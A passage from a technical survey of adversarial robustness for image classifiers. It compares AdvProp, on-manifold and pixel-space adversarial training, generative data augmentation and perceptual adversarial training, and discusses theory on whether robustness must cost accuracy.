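The auxiliary layers are needed only for training, and the finished network runs without them. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp on ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with normal training and with adversarial training that had only one set of normalisation layers. These are the accuracies on unaltered ImageNet images:

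| Network | Clean images only | Adversarial training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

So off-manifold images may still be useful for training, despite the usual loss of accuracy. Much of the loss on these networks seems to come from using the same normalisation for two different kinds of image. Another test, on a more accurate family of classifiers called EfficientNets, supports this explanation. Xie and colleagues ran clean images through the auxiliary normalisation layers of networks trained with AdvProp, keeping all the other weights the same. Accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on the smallest network and 1.9 on the largest.

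Normalisation is only part of the explanation. The largest network in that comparison, EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.5% with clean images only, 85.1% with adversarial training and shared normalisation, and 85.2% with AdvProp, so nearly all of the gain came without the second set of layers. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can learn clean and adversarial images at once, and that this was easier because their perturbations were small, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. Earlier studies that found a loss used 16. Size alone was not enough, though, because even the large ResNet-200 lost accuracy when the normalisation was shared.

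AdvProp also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 37.7% to 44.7%. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that classifiers often get wrong, for example because fog or another object hides part of the scene. These photographs are on the manifold by any definition, and training on noise improved accuracy on them even though the noise leaves the manifold.

AdvProp is best understood as data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. Compared with basic preprocessing, AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of conventional image alterations, raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.5 points. AdvProp raised it by 0.9 points, and using both raised it by 1.2. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and they tested on clean, distorted and difficult images but not against PGD attacks. Their results therefore do not show that one network can have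 both high clean accuracy and high adversarial robustness.

Adversarial training also takes more computation, since every step includes an attack. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version cut to 15 passes through the data, to match the computation of normal training, reached only 66.8% accuracy. With a fixed amount of computation, training longer on clean images might therefore work better.

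### Adversarial selection or just more images?

Generators now produce much better images than they did in 2018, so they should be less of an obstacle. The evidence so far suggests that choosing moderately hard images helps more than adding generated images without selecting for difficulty, but that selecting too aggressively hurts.

Adding generated images to the training set without selecting among them gives mixed results. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained each generator only on the classifier's own training images. They tested four kinds of generator, including diffusion models, with four classifiers on six datasets, and added up to eight generated images for each real one.

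Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the least accurate classifier gained the most and the most accurate one gained little or nothing. On Fashion-MNIST, where the benefit of on-manifold training had faded, every generator barely changed accuracy. Conventional augmentation, such as random rotations and crops, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

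Kua and Song explain the importance of the generator with a bound:

$$|R_P(f)-R_G(f)| \le d_{TV}(P,G)$$

Here $R_P(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on real images, and $R_G(f)$ is its error rate on generated ones. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions assign to the same set of images. If this distance is small, $R_G(f)$ is a good estimate of $R_P(f)$.

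The bound applies to images drawn at random from the generator, so it gives less assurance about on-manifold training, where an adversarial search can find the few images that the generator gets wrong. A generator could therefore be very close to the real data on average and still produce misleading adversarial examples.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues made the most direct comparison between selecting generated images and adding more of them, using a method called Deliberate Practice. They trained a classifier on generated images until its accuracy on real validation images stopped improving. Then they steered a diffusion model towards images the classifier was unsure about, added these to the training set and continued training. On ImageNet, 640,000 images produced this way gave higher accuracy than 13 million unselected ones, with the same number of training steps.

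They also ran a test on 100 ImageNet classes, each time adding 130,000 images to a training set of the same size. They chose the images that the classifier was least sure about from pools of up to 2.4 million. Accuracy rose as the pool grew, but fell when the selection became too strict. They think the strictest selection picked harmful outliers. This is plausible, since an image can be hard to classify because the generator failed to draw what the prompt requested.

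This is good evidence for selection, but it is not quite a test of on-manifold adversarial training, because the method searches for uncertainty rather than for images that raise the loss on the stated label, as an adversarial attack does. The classifiers also trained on no real images, and the best reached only 55.1% on ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for a classifier trained on real ones. The generator was trained on a large outside collection of images, so it is harder to tell where an improvement came from. Kua and Song cite earlier studies in which real images retrieved from such a collection matched or beat the generated ones.

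Selection can also help when real training images are available. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) identified the 30% to 40% of training images that a classifier was slow to learn, and used a diffusion model to make variations of only those. This gave higher accuracy than making variations of every image or making the same number of variations of randomly chosen images.

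The method finds the slow images by dividing the classifier's early outputs into two clusters and taking the cluster with the higher average loss. Picking the individual images with the highest loss, or those the classifier got wrong, worked less well. Adversarial training may have a similar problem, since it also seeks high loss. The generated images also had to stay close to real ones. When the diffusion model started from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of a real photograph, the extra images made accuracy worse than no augmentation.

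Diversity may matter more than difficulty when selecting training examples. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) attributes the differences in accuracy between augmentation methods mainly to the diversity of the generated images. Searching for the hardest image near each training image does nothing to ensure diversity.

None of these studies compares worst-case latent search with random generation while holding the generator, the number of images and the real training data constant. Stutz and colleagues came closest to testing adversarial selection itself by comparing it with random latent changes, but they used small greyscale images.

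On-manifold adversarial training with a modern generator has helped in one unusual task, detecting AI-generated images. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt to Stable Diffusion fixed and adjusted its random starting noise until a detector mistook the resulting image for a real photograph. They made 6,000 such images and continued training the detector on data that included them. They report that this significantly improved its performance on images from generators it had not trained on.

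Detecting AI-generated images avoids the hardest problem with on-manifold examples, which is that the search for them can change the correct label. Anything Stable Diffusion produces is AI-generated by definition, so the label stays the same. The result is evidence of transfer to new sources of images, not of higher accuracy on ordinary test data.

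## Does robustness learned on the manifold carry over to attacks off it, and the reverse?

On-manifold training gives almost no protection against ordinary pixel attacks, and ordinary adversarial training gives only a little against on-manifold attacks. Training on both kinds of attack can make a classifier robust to both. It also helps against some attacks not used in training, but how much is uncertain because few experiments have measured this and their figures do not always agree.

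### A dataset that lies exactly on its manifold

A poor generator changes both the training data and the perturbations, so either could explain a failure to transfer. Lin and colleagues removed this ambiguity by building a dataset, OM-ImageNet, from generated images.

They selected 69,480 training photographs and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, and trained StyleGAN on the training photographs. One part of StyleGAN turns random numbers into a style code $w$, and a second network, $g$, turns the style code into a picture. For each photograph $x_i$, they searched for the style code whose picture matched it best:

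$$w_i = \arg\min_w \; \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w), x_i) + \|g(w)-x_i\|_1$$

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. This matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The other term adds up the pixel differences. OM-ImageNet consists of the resulting images $g(w_i)$, each with the label of its photograph.

The manifold is exact because Lin and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated pictures. They did not find the manifold of real photographs. The replacement makes a noticeable difference, since a classifier trained normally on the generated pictures got 74.7% of the generated test pictures right but only 67.2% of the original photographs.

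They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers in several ways. Ordinary adversarial training used five steps of PGD and let each pixel change by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. On-manifold training also used five steps, but changed the style code by up to 0.02 per coordinate. Dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT) adds the two worst-case losses together:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i)+\delta,\, y_i\big) \;+\; \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\, g(w_i+\lambda),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

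Here $\epsilon$ is the pixel budget and $\eta$ the latent budget. The tests used 50-step versions of both attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On-manifold | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Combined (DMAT) | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

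On-manifold training did not help against the 50-step pixel attack. Against a one-step pixel attack, it gave 21.7% accuracy compared with 2.6% for normal training, so someone using only this weaker attack would have concluded that some robustness transferred. In the other direction, ordinary adversarial training raised on-manifold robustness from almost nothing to 7%. Compared with the specialised methods, combined training had one point less pixel robustness and seven points less on-manifold robustness, but it kept nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy.

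Lin and colleagues also tried on-manifold training with a one-step attack. Clean accuracy rose further, to 80.77%, but on-manifold robustness fell to 20.19%. So accuracy and robustness can trade off on the manifold too, at least between weaker and stronger training attacks.

### The same result with other generators

OM-ImageNet has only ten classes, and the latent perturbation budget was small. It also uses one generator for all the classes, so some of the remaining on-manifold errors may be on images that no longer clearly show their original class.

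These limits matter less for the failure to transfer, because Xiao and colleagues also found it with a different kind of generator on other datasets. On MNIST, a network with on-manifold training had 96.8% accuracy under the on-manifold attack but only 2.1% under PGD. A network with ordinary adversarial training had 95.5% under PGD but only 15.5% under the on-manifold attack. Combining the two kinds of training gave about 96% against both attacks, though MNIST is an easy dataset.

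On CIFAR-10, the network given on-manifold training kept 26.7% accuracy against on-manifold attacks and 3.2% against PGD. Ordinary adversarial training gave 8.5% and 50.2%, and combined training gave 28.5% and 49.8%. On all three datasets that Xiao and colleagues tested themselves (the third was CIFAR-100), on-manifold training left the network slightly more vulnerable to PGD than normal training did. They also list ImageNet results, but these repeat the OM-ImageNet figures and add no evidence.

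On-manifold training lowered clean accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3% to 45.2% on CIFAR-100, so the earlier accuracy gain did not recur. The generator produced blurred images on CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the loss there. Robustness therefore fails to transfer with both good and bad generators, but the accuracy gain seems to need a good one.

Xiao and colleagues also trained with their subspace attack, which needs no latent budget, so its results don't depend on how that budget was chosen. On CIFAR10, limiting the pixel perturbations to the 100 directions in which the training images vary most gave 96.2% clean accuracy, the highest for any number of directions tried, but such training did not improve robustness to unrestricted PGD.

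*OMG-ATTACK* (2023) adds some evidence from on-manifold images generated by a separate network. These images fooled a traffic-sign classifier trained against one-step pixel attacks 64.6% of the time, while PGD succeeded 16.8% of the time. The two attacks had different budgets, so we can't infer much about which is stronger, but the training clearly left the classifier vulnerable to the generated images.

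### Why ordinary adversarial training neglects on-manifold directions

Xiao and colleagues explain the neglect with a simple model in which each class follows a normal distribution. The distribution is wide in some directions, which represent the manifold, and narrow in others, which represent directions off it. The loss measures how improbable a point is under the model's estimate of the distribution. Apart from a term that does not depend on $x$, it is

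$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ amounts to dividing by the variance, so a short step in a narrow direction raises the loss much more than the same step in a wide one. An attack with a fixed budget therefore spends most of it on narrow directions. Training against that attack increases the variance that the model assigns to each direction:

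$$\frac{v'}{v} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\kappa v} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{\kappa v}}$$

Here $v$ is the true variance in a direction, $v'$ is the variance the trained model assigns to it, and $\kappa$ is a constant that grows as the attack budget shrinks. If $\kappa$ is 100, the model increases a variance of 1 by about 2% but multiplies a variance of 0.01 by 2.6. The model gives less weight to directions with higher assigned variance, so training reduces the weight on low-variance directions and hardly changes it on high-variance ones.

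Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR10 fit this account. For networks with ordinary adversarial training, the adversarial examples had more variance than the clean images in the directions where clean images vary least. With on-manifold training, the extra variance was in the directions where clean images vary most.

The model explains much less well why on-manifold training works. When the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, on-manifold training multiplies the variance in every manifold direction by the same factor. The relative weights stay the same, so the classifier should classify on-manifold images exactly as before. But real networks change a great deal, as the rise from 0.26% to 27.53% on OM-ImageNet shows. The model's attack also pushes points away from the centre of their own class, while an attack on a real classifier searches for images that resemble another class.

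### Attacks absent from training

Lin and colleagues tested their classifiers on seven further attacks. Some search for the most damaging pattern of fog or snow, while others warp the image (elastic), add striped noise (Gabor) or alter the image's compressed encoding (JPEG). The last two perturb pixels within L2 and L1 budgets. The classifiers had the following accuracies on OM-ImageNet:

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | On-manifold training | Combined training |
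|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76% | 22.39% | 31.78% |
| Snow | 46.39% | 28.38% | 51.19% |
| Elastic | 50.32% | 48.74% | 56.09% |
| Gabor | 50.43% | 5.19% | 51.61% |
| JPEG | 10.23% | 0.49% | 14.31% |
| L2 | 41.98% | 5.92% | 51.36% |
| L1 | 21.21% | 14.67% | 29.68% |

On-manifold training alone did better than ordinary adversarial training only on fog, plausibly because fog changes an image smoothly, as a change of lighting would, and StyleGAN can produce similar changes by altering the style code. It cannot produce Gabor stripes this way. If this is right, on-manifold training transfers to unfamiliar attacks that resemble variation in the generator's images, and hardly at all to others.

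Combined training did best on all seven. Part of its lead comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images, because it can lose more accuracy under attack and still match the other classifiers. Dividing each classifier's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images roughly corrects for this. After the correction, combined training still leads ordinary training by 41% to 27% on fog and by 66% to 57% on the L2 attack, but it trails by 66% to 69% on Gabor noise.

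Lin and colleagues repeated the tests on the original photographs, which the generator does not reproduce exactly. Combined training again gave higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training on clean images (74.7% vs. 71.1%), under fog (36.3% vs. 23.3%) and under the L2 attack (48.4% vs. 39.7%). It did slightly worse under Gabor noise and PGD. The benefit therefore extends a little beyond generated images, although the generated test images imitate these same photographs.

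Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean images and adversarial StyleGAN images, without any pixel attacks. They report better robustness to pixel perturbations as well as to recolouring and warping, which seems to contradict the OM-ImageNet result.

The difference may come from what the attacks changed. StyleGAN has a style code and separate noise inputs that control fine detail. Lin and colleagues perturbed only the style code. Poursaeed and colleagues also perturbed the noise inputs and describe the resulting changes as barely noticeable, so their classifiers may have trained on something quite close to ordinary pixel perturbations, even though a generator produced every image. They also limited the number of attack steps rather than the size of the perturbation, so their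 attack could move further than the 0.02 that OM-ImageNet training allowed.

### Perturbing the code and the pixels together

In *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested combined training (DMAT) on CIFAR10 using a generative adversarial network (GAN) that does not fit the data exactly. DMAT was less accurate than ordinary adversarial training on clean images (82.8% vs. 84.2%) and under PGD (45.0% vs. 49.9%), but more accurate on held-out JPEG attacks (38.4% vs. 26.7%) and L2 attacks (28.6% vs. 18.8%). Lau and colleagues attribute this improvement to the inexact images, which presumably add variety. If so, an improvement on unfamiliar attacks is not good evidence that a method has captured the manifold.

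Their own method replaces the GAN with a normalizing flow, a generator made of invertible steps. Every image then has a code that decodes to exactly that image, with no reconstruction error. The attack perturbs the code and the pixels of a single image at the same time:

$$\max_{\lambda,\,\delta} \; L\big(\theta,\; G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta,\; y\big)$$

The full method also blends pairs of training images and attacks the blend. Without blending, training with the flow gave 82.8% clean accuracy and 53.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 76.4% and 47.0% when the same attack used a GAN.

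Lau and colleagues say the flow makes the manifold exact, but an invertible generator can produce every possible image, including television static, so its range doesn't separate natural images from any others. Only the limit on the latent perturbation keeps the perturbed images plausible, and it works to the extent that the flow places implausible images far from real ones in latent space.

A joint attack also allows larger changes overall, so a larger pixel budget alone might do as well. Doubling the budget of ordinary adversarial training gave 52.8% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the joint attack, and better results on the held-out JPEG and L2 attacks. But clean accuracy fell to 68.9%, and accuracy under elastic warping was 47.1%, compared with 59.7% for the joint attack. The joint attack's main advantage was similar pixel robustness with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

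It is less clear how much of this requires a manifold. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that uses no generator and penalises a model when its output changes under a pixel perturbation. On CIFAR10, it reached 53.9% accuracy under PGD, while the full joint method reached 53.7%. The joint method did better than TRADES on elastic warping and worse on JPEG.

On OM-ImageNet, the joint method had the highest accuracy of the methods compared under every attack, including 50.9% under the pixel attack and 23.9% under the on-manifold attack. But its clean accuracy was 73.7%, about four points below DMAT and one point below normal training, so it lost the gain in clean accuracy from on-manifold training.

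Small differences in these experiments may be unreliable. Lin and colleagues report that a TRADES classifier kept 18.1% accuracy under the fog attack on OM-ImageNet, but Lau and colleagues got 26.9% with the same architecture and penalty weight. The two results differ by almost nine points, while DMAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training on fog was twelve. Compared with the newer TRADES figures, DMAT is less than a point ahead on snow and elastic warping and four points behind on Gabor noise. It still leads by about four or five points on fog, JPEG and L2, and its clean accuracy is higher.

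Lau and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with 15 types of common corruption. These corruptions are not optimised to fool a classifier, so the test is closer to actual use. Accuracy was 74.3% with normal training, 82.7% with ordinary adversarial training and 84.6% with the joint method, so off-manifold perturbations alone produced most of the improvement.

Without any pixel perturbation, the joint method raised clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 95.2% to 96.9%. In the same comparison, an earlier flow-based method reached 96.6% with adversarial changes to the latent code and 96.3% with random changes. Stutz and colleagues had found no benefit from random latent changes, so searching for adversarial changes may matter less when the generator reproduces images exactly.

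### Restricting perturbations by how they look

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, introduced, restricts perturbations in another way. It allows any altered image that looks almost the same as the original, whether or not it resembles real data. The budget is a limit on LPIPS distance:

$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde{x})\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

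Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of the activations that image $x$ produces in every layer of a network, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate. The network can be a separate one or the classifier being trained. When it is the classifier, PAT measures each perturbation by how far it moves the classifier's own activations, but still searches over images. Every activation it trains on therefore comes from some input image, unlike those in latent adversarial training.

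Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS by asking people whether an original and an altered image looked the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. Attacks that were about equally visible had similar LPIPS distances, while their L2 and L-infinity distances varied widely. A moderate LPIPS budget can therefore cover many attacks that would require a very large pixel budget.

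On 100 ImageNet classes, a model trained with perceptual adversarial training (PAT) correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five attacks tested: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. PAT used none of these attacks in training. Models adversarially trained with L2 and L-infinity perturbations scored 12.3% and 0.5% on the same measure, even though each had trained on one of the five attacks.

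PAT reduced clean accuracy to 72.6%, from 89.1% with normal training, so a restriction can improve transfer to unfamiliar attacks without improving accuracy on ordinary images. PAT also did worse than L-infinity training on the attacks that L-infinity training uses, keeping 45.0% accuracy compared with 55.7%.

The protection also depends on the measure of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest LPIPS attack reduced the same PAT classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. *R-LPIPS* (2023) found that PAT classifiers were highly vulnerable to attacks using a version of LPIPS designed to resist adversarial manipulation. Like a generator, a perceptual measure is an approximation, and an attack can exploit images that one approximation excludes and another allows.

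### Recent evidence from face recognition

*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) combines latent and pixel perturbations to defend face recognition. Its attack adjusts a face's latent code in StyleGAN3 until a recognition model no longer matches the resulting image to another photograph of the same person. These edits may slightly change the person's age, pose or expression. The defence trains on clean photographs, edited faces, and edited faces with small PGD perturbations added.

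It raised robust accuracy against their latent attack by up to 28.6%, while defences designed for other kinds of attack raised it by at most 6.0%. This agrees with the earlier finding that pixel defences do little against on-manifold attacks. Adding pixel perturbations to training did not reduce robustness to the latent attack, so the two kinds of training were compatible here too.

The defence also raised robust accuracy by up to 46.3% against DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack that it had not trained on. Some of that gain may be ordinary pixel robustness rather than transfer from one kind of semantic edit to another. Shapira and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which removes fine noise but leaves visible edits mostly intact, made DiffPrivate much less successful. DiffPrivate must therefore rely partly on imperceptible noise, which the defence had trained against directly. The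 test sets were also small, with 216 pairs of photographs from one dataset and 156 from another.

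## Why do the two kinds of robustness come apart, and must robustness cost accuracy?

On-manifold training on OM-ImageNet left a classifier with almost no resistance to pixel attacks, even though the generator fitted the data exactly. The cause is easy to see in a classifier with only two inputs, which can fail in the same way.

### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose the data consist of two points, $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, 0)$ with label $-1$. The second coordinate is always zero, like a background pixel that is black in every image, so the manifold is the horizontal axis. The classifier answers with the sign of

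$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 10$$

The classifier gets both points right, because $x_2$ is 0 at each and its weight of 10 has no effect. But if an attacker moves $x_2$ from 0 to −0.11, the score at $(1, 0)$ drops from 1 to −0.1 and the prediction flips. Along the manifold, the attacker would have to move $x_1$ by more than 1, about nine times as far.

On-manifold training can't repair $w_2$. With the logistic loss, $L = \log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, the gradient for this weight is

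$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\,y\, x_2\, \sigma(-y f(x)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Every point on the manifold has $x_2 = 0$, including every point an on-manifold attack can reach. The gradient with respect to $w_2$ is therefore zero, and $w_2$ stays at 10 however long training lasts.

Ordinary adversarial training does repair it. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2, the worst score at $(1, 0)$ is

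$$w_1 - 0.2\,(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 1 - 2.2 = -1.2$$

The perturbed points have a nonzero $x_2$, so $w_2$ now receives a gradient and shrinks. Once $w_2$ reaches zero, the worst score is 0.8 and no attack within the budget succeeds. The classifier still gets both original points right, so in this example robustness costs no accuracy.

Training on the manifold can make the classifier more robust indirectly, by raising $w_1$ until $w_2$ matters relatively little. Here, $w_1$ above 2.5 would be enough. But the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so each further unit of $w_1$ takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. With 700 always-black pixels, each with a stray weight of 0.1, $w_1$ would have to exceed 17.5. In normal training with a small fixed step size, that would take over three million times as long as reaching 2.5.

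Ordinary adversarial training also has a gap, because it only controls the classifier's answers within 0.2 of the training points. If $(0.5, 0)$ is a plausible input, a classifier more flexible than a straight line could still misclassify it, and an on-manifold attack that moves more than 0.2 could find the error. This would explain why pixel training gave so little on-manifold robustness on OM-ImageNet.

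### A version in which robustness costs accuracy

Now suppose $x_2$ is always 0.05 times the label, while $x_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_2$ is 100% accurate, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can turn 0.05 into −0.05 and vice versa, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

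No classifier can exceed 90% accuracy under this attack. Take the common point $(1, 0.05)$, which has label $+1$. The attacker can move it to $(1, -0.05)$, which also occurs in the data as an exception with label $-1$. Whichever label the classifier assigns to $(1, -0.05)$ is wrong for either the moved point or the exception. To protect the common points, it must misclassify the exceptions even without an attack, so its clean accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

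Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a result of this kind for a less artificial distribution. One feature equals the label with probability $p$. Another $d$ features are each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $y$ is the label and $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature reveals almost nothing, but their average has a variance of only $1/d$, so it predicts the label more than 99% of the time if $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ can be as small as 0.03. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can then shift every weak feature until the average points to the wrong label. They proved that

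$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the bound holds for every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution.

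Stutz and colleagues reply that this attacker changes the true label. In the two-input version, the attacked point $(1, -0.05)$ has label $-1$ every time it occurs in the data, so a classifier that predicts $-1$ is correct. Their definition of an adversarial example requires the original label to remain the most probable one. In the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues use, with $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, more than 99% of attacked points also violate this requirement.

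The reply is correct about these distributions, but it shows less than it seems to, because this definition rules out any conflict between robustness and the highest possible accuracy, whatever the data. The most accurate possible classifier always picks the most probable label, so under this definition it can't have any adversarial examples.

Researchers who experiment on images also use a different standard, since they assume that perturbations within the budget don't change the label. If $x_2$ were a faint texture, a person would ignore it, so altering it wouldn't change their answer, but they would also mislabel 10% of the unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen on real benchmarks, where models sometimes beat people, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore.

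Stutz and colleagues also found in experiments that, for networks without adversarial training, extra training data lowered test error but barely changed the success rate of pixel attacks. Better accuracy therefore did not make these networks less robust. This is weak evidence against a tradeoff, because attacks on some of the networks succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every training set size, so those networks could hardly have become less robust.

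Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy on real images depends on how close the classes are. In the two-input version, points with opposite labels are 0.1 apart in $x_2$, so the conflict begins at a budget of 0.05, where the attacker can move points of both classes to the same place. With a budget of 0.04, classifying by the sign of $x_2$ would be 100% accurate and fully robust.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

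Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance on four image datasets. For each dataset, they found the closest pair of images with different labels, using the L-infinity distance with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the datasets are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

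| Dataset | Attack budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images that were duplicated or very noisy, and Restricted ImageNet had a handful of similar cases. In every dataset, the distance between images with different labels is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move two such images to the same point. On MNIST, this is true even at the larger budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

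They also proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever classes are separated like this, with any two possible inputs with different labels at least $2r$ apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer doesn't change. They conclude that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic. The classes in the proof by Tsipras and colleagues are not separated, because their normal distributions overlap. That proof also requires a perturbation budget that is large compared with the gap between the class averages.

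This is a good argument against the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on these datasets, but it does not help much in finding the robust classifier. The classifier in the proof compares an image with every possible member of each class. With only the training images to compare against, the nearest image to a photograph of a dog may well be of a cat, even though it is more than 0.2 away. L-infinity separation is also easy to achieve, since two photographs need to differ by 0.2 at only one pixel, and almost any two that aren't near-duplicates do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that closer pairs with different labels may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

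### When low-dimensional data make the tradeoff disappear

The separation theorem makes no use of a manifold. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, do use one, and prove that low-dimensional structure can make the tradeoff vanish. In their model, each input is

$$x = \varphi(Wz)$$

where $z$ is a latent code with $k$ coordinates and $W$ is a matrix that turns it into $d$ coordinates, with $d$ larger than $k$. The function $\varphi$ acts on each coordinate separately and always increases at some minimum rate. In one version of the model, the codes of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means. In the other, all codes follow one normal distribution, and the probability of a positive label increases with a weighted sum of the code's coordinates.

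They study the boundary risk, which is the chance that a classifier gets an input right but fails on some perturbed version of it. For the most accurate possible classifier, they prove that this risk goes to zero as $d$ grows, provided that

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}{\sigma_{\min}(W)} \to 0$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget in the $L_p$ norm, with $p \ge 2$, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any direction in the latent space. If $\varphi$ is the identity and $p = 2$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as moving the latent code by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}(W)$. When $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is large, this distance is tiny, so only inputs very close to the class boundary are at risk.

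How widely the result applies depends on whether the budget is measured in L2 or L-infinity. Suppose every input coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class and $W$ stretches all latent directions equally, so that $\sigma_{\min}(W) = \sqrt{d/k}$. For an L2 budget, the condition becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/d} \to 0$, so adding pixels to data of the same intrinsic dimension is enough to satisfy it. For an L-infinity budget, the condition becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{k} \to 0$, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because an L-infinity attacker can change every pixel and so also benefits from extra ones. With 30 latent dimensions, the L-infinity budget would have to be well below 0.18 of a pixel's standard deviation.

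The guarantee also applies only to the best classifier, which ignores everything off the manifold. Other classifiers may not benefit. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier using only the first coordinate keeps a positive boundary risk however large $d$ becomes.

Adversarial training can find a robust classifier in this model without knowing the manifold, at least when both the classifier and the map from code to input are linear. For an L2 budget, the loss that training minimises is

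$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i\, x_i^\top\theta - \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)$$

where $\theta$ holds the classifier's weights, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell$ is a decreasing loss. Any part of $\theta$ that points off the manifold adds nothing to $x_i^\top\theta$ but makes $\|\theta\|_2$ larger, so training removes it. This is what happened to $w_2$ in the first worked example.

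### Why normal training does not find the robust classifier

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that the problem with $w_2$ also occurs in a simple neural network. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Training changes these weights but not the output layer. The data lie in a flat subspace with $d-\ell$ of the input space's $d$ dimensions.

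In those leftover directions, every training input is zero and the weights receive no gradient, so they keep the random values they started with. For any input $x_0$ in the subspace, with high probability,

$$\big\|\Pi_{\perp}\nabla N(x_0)\big\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

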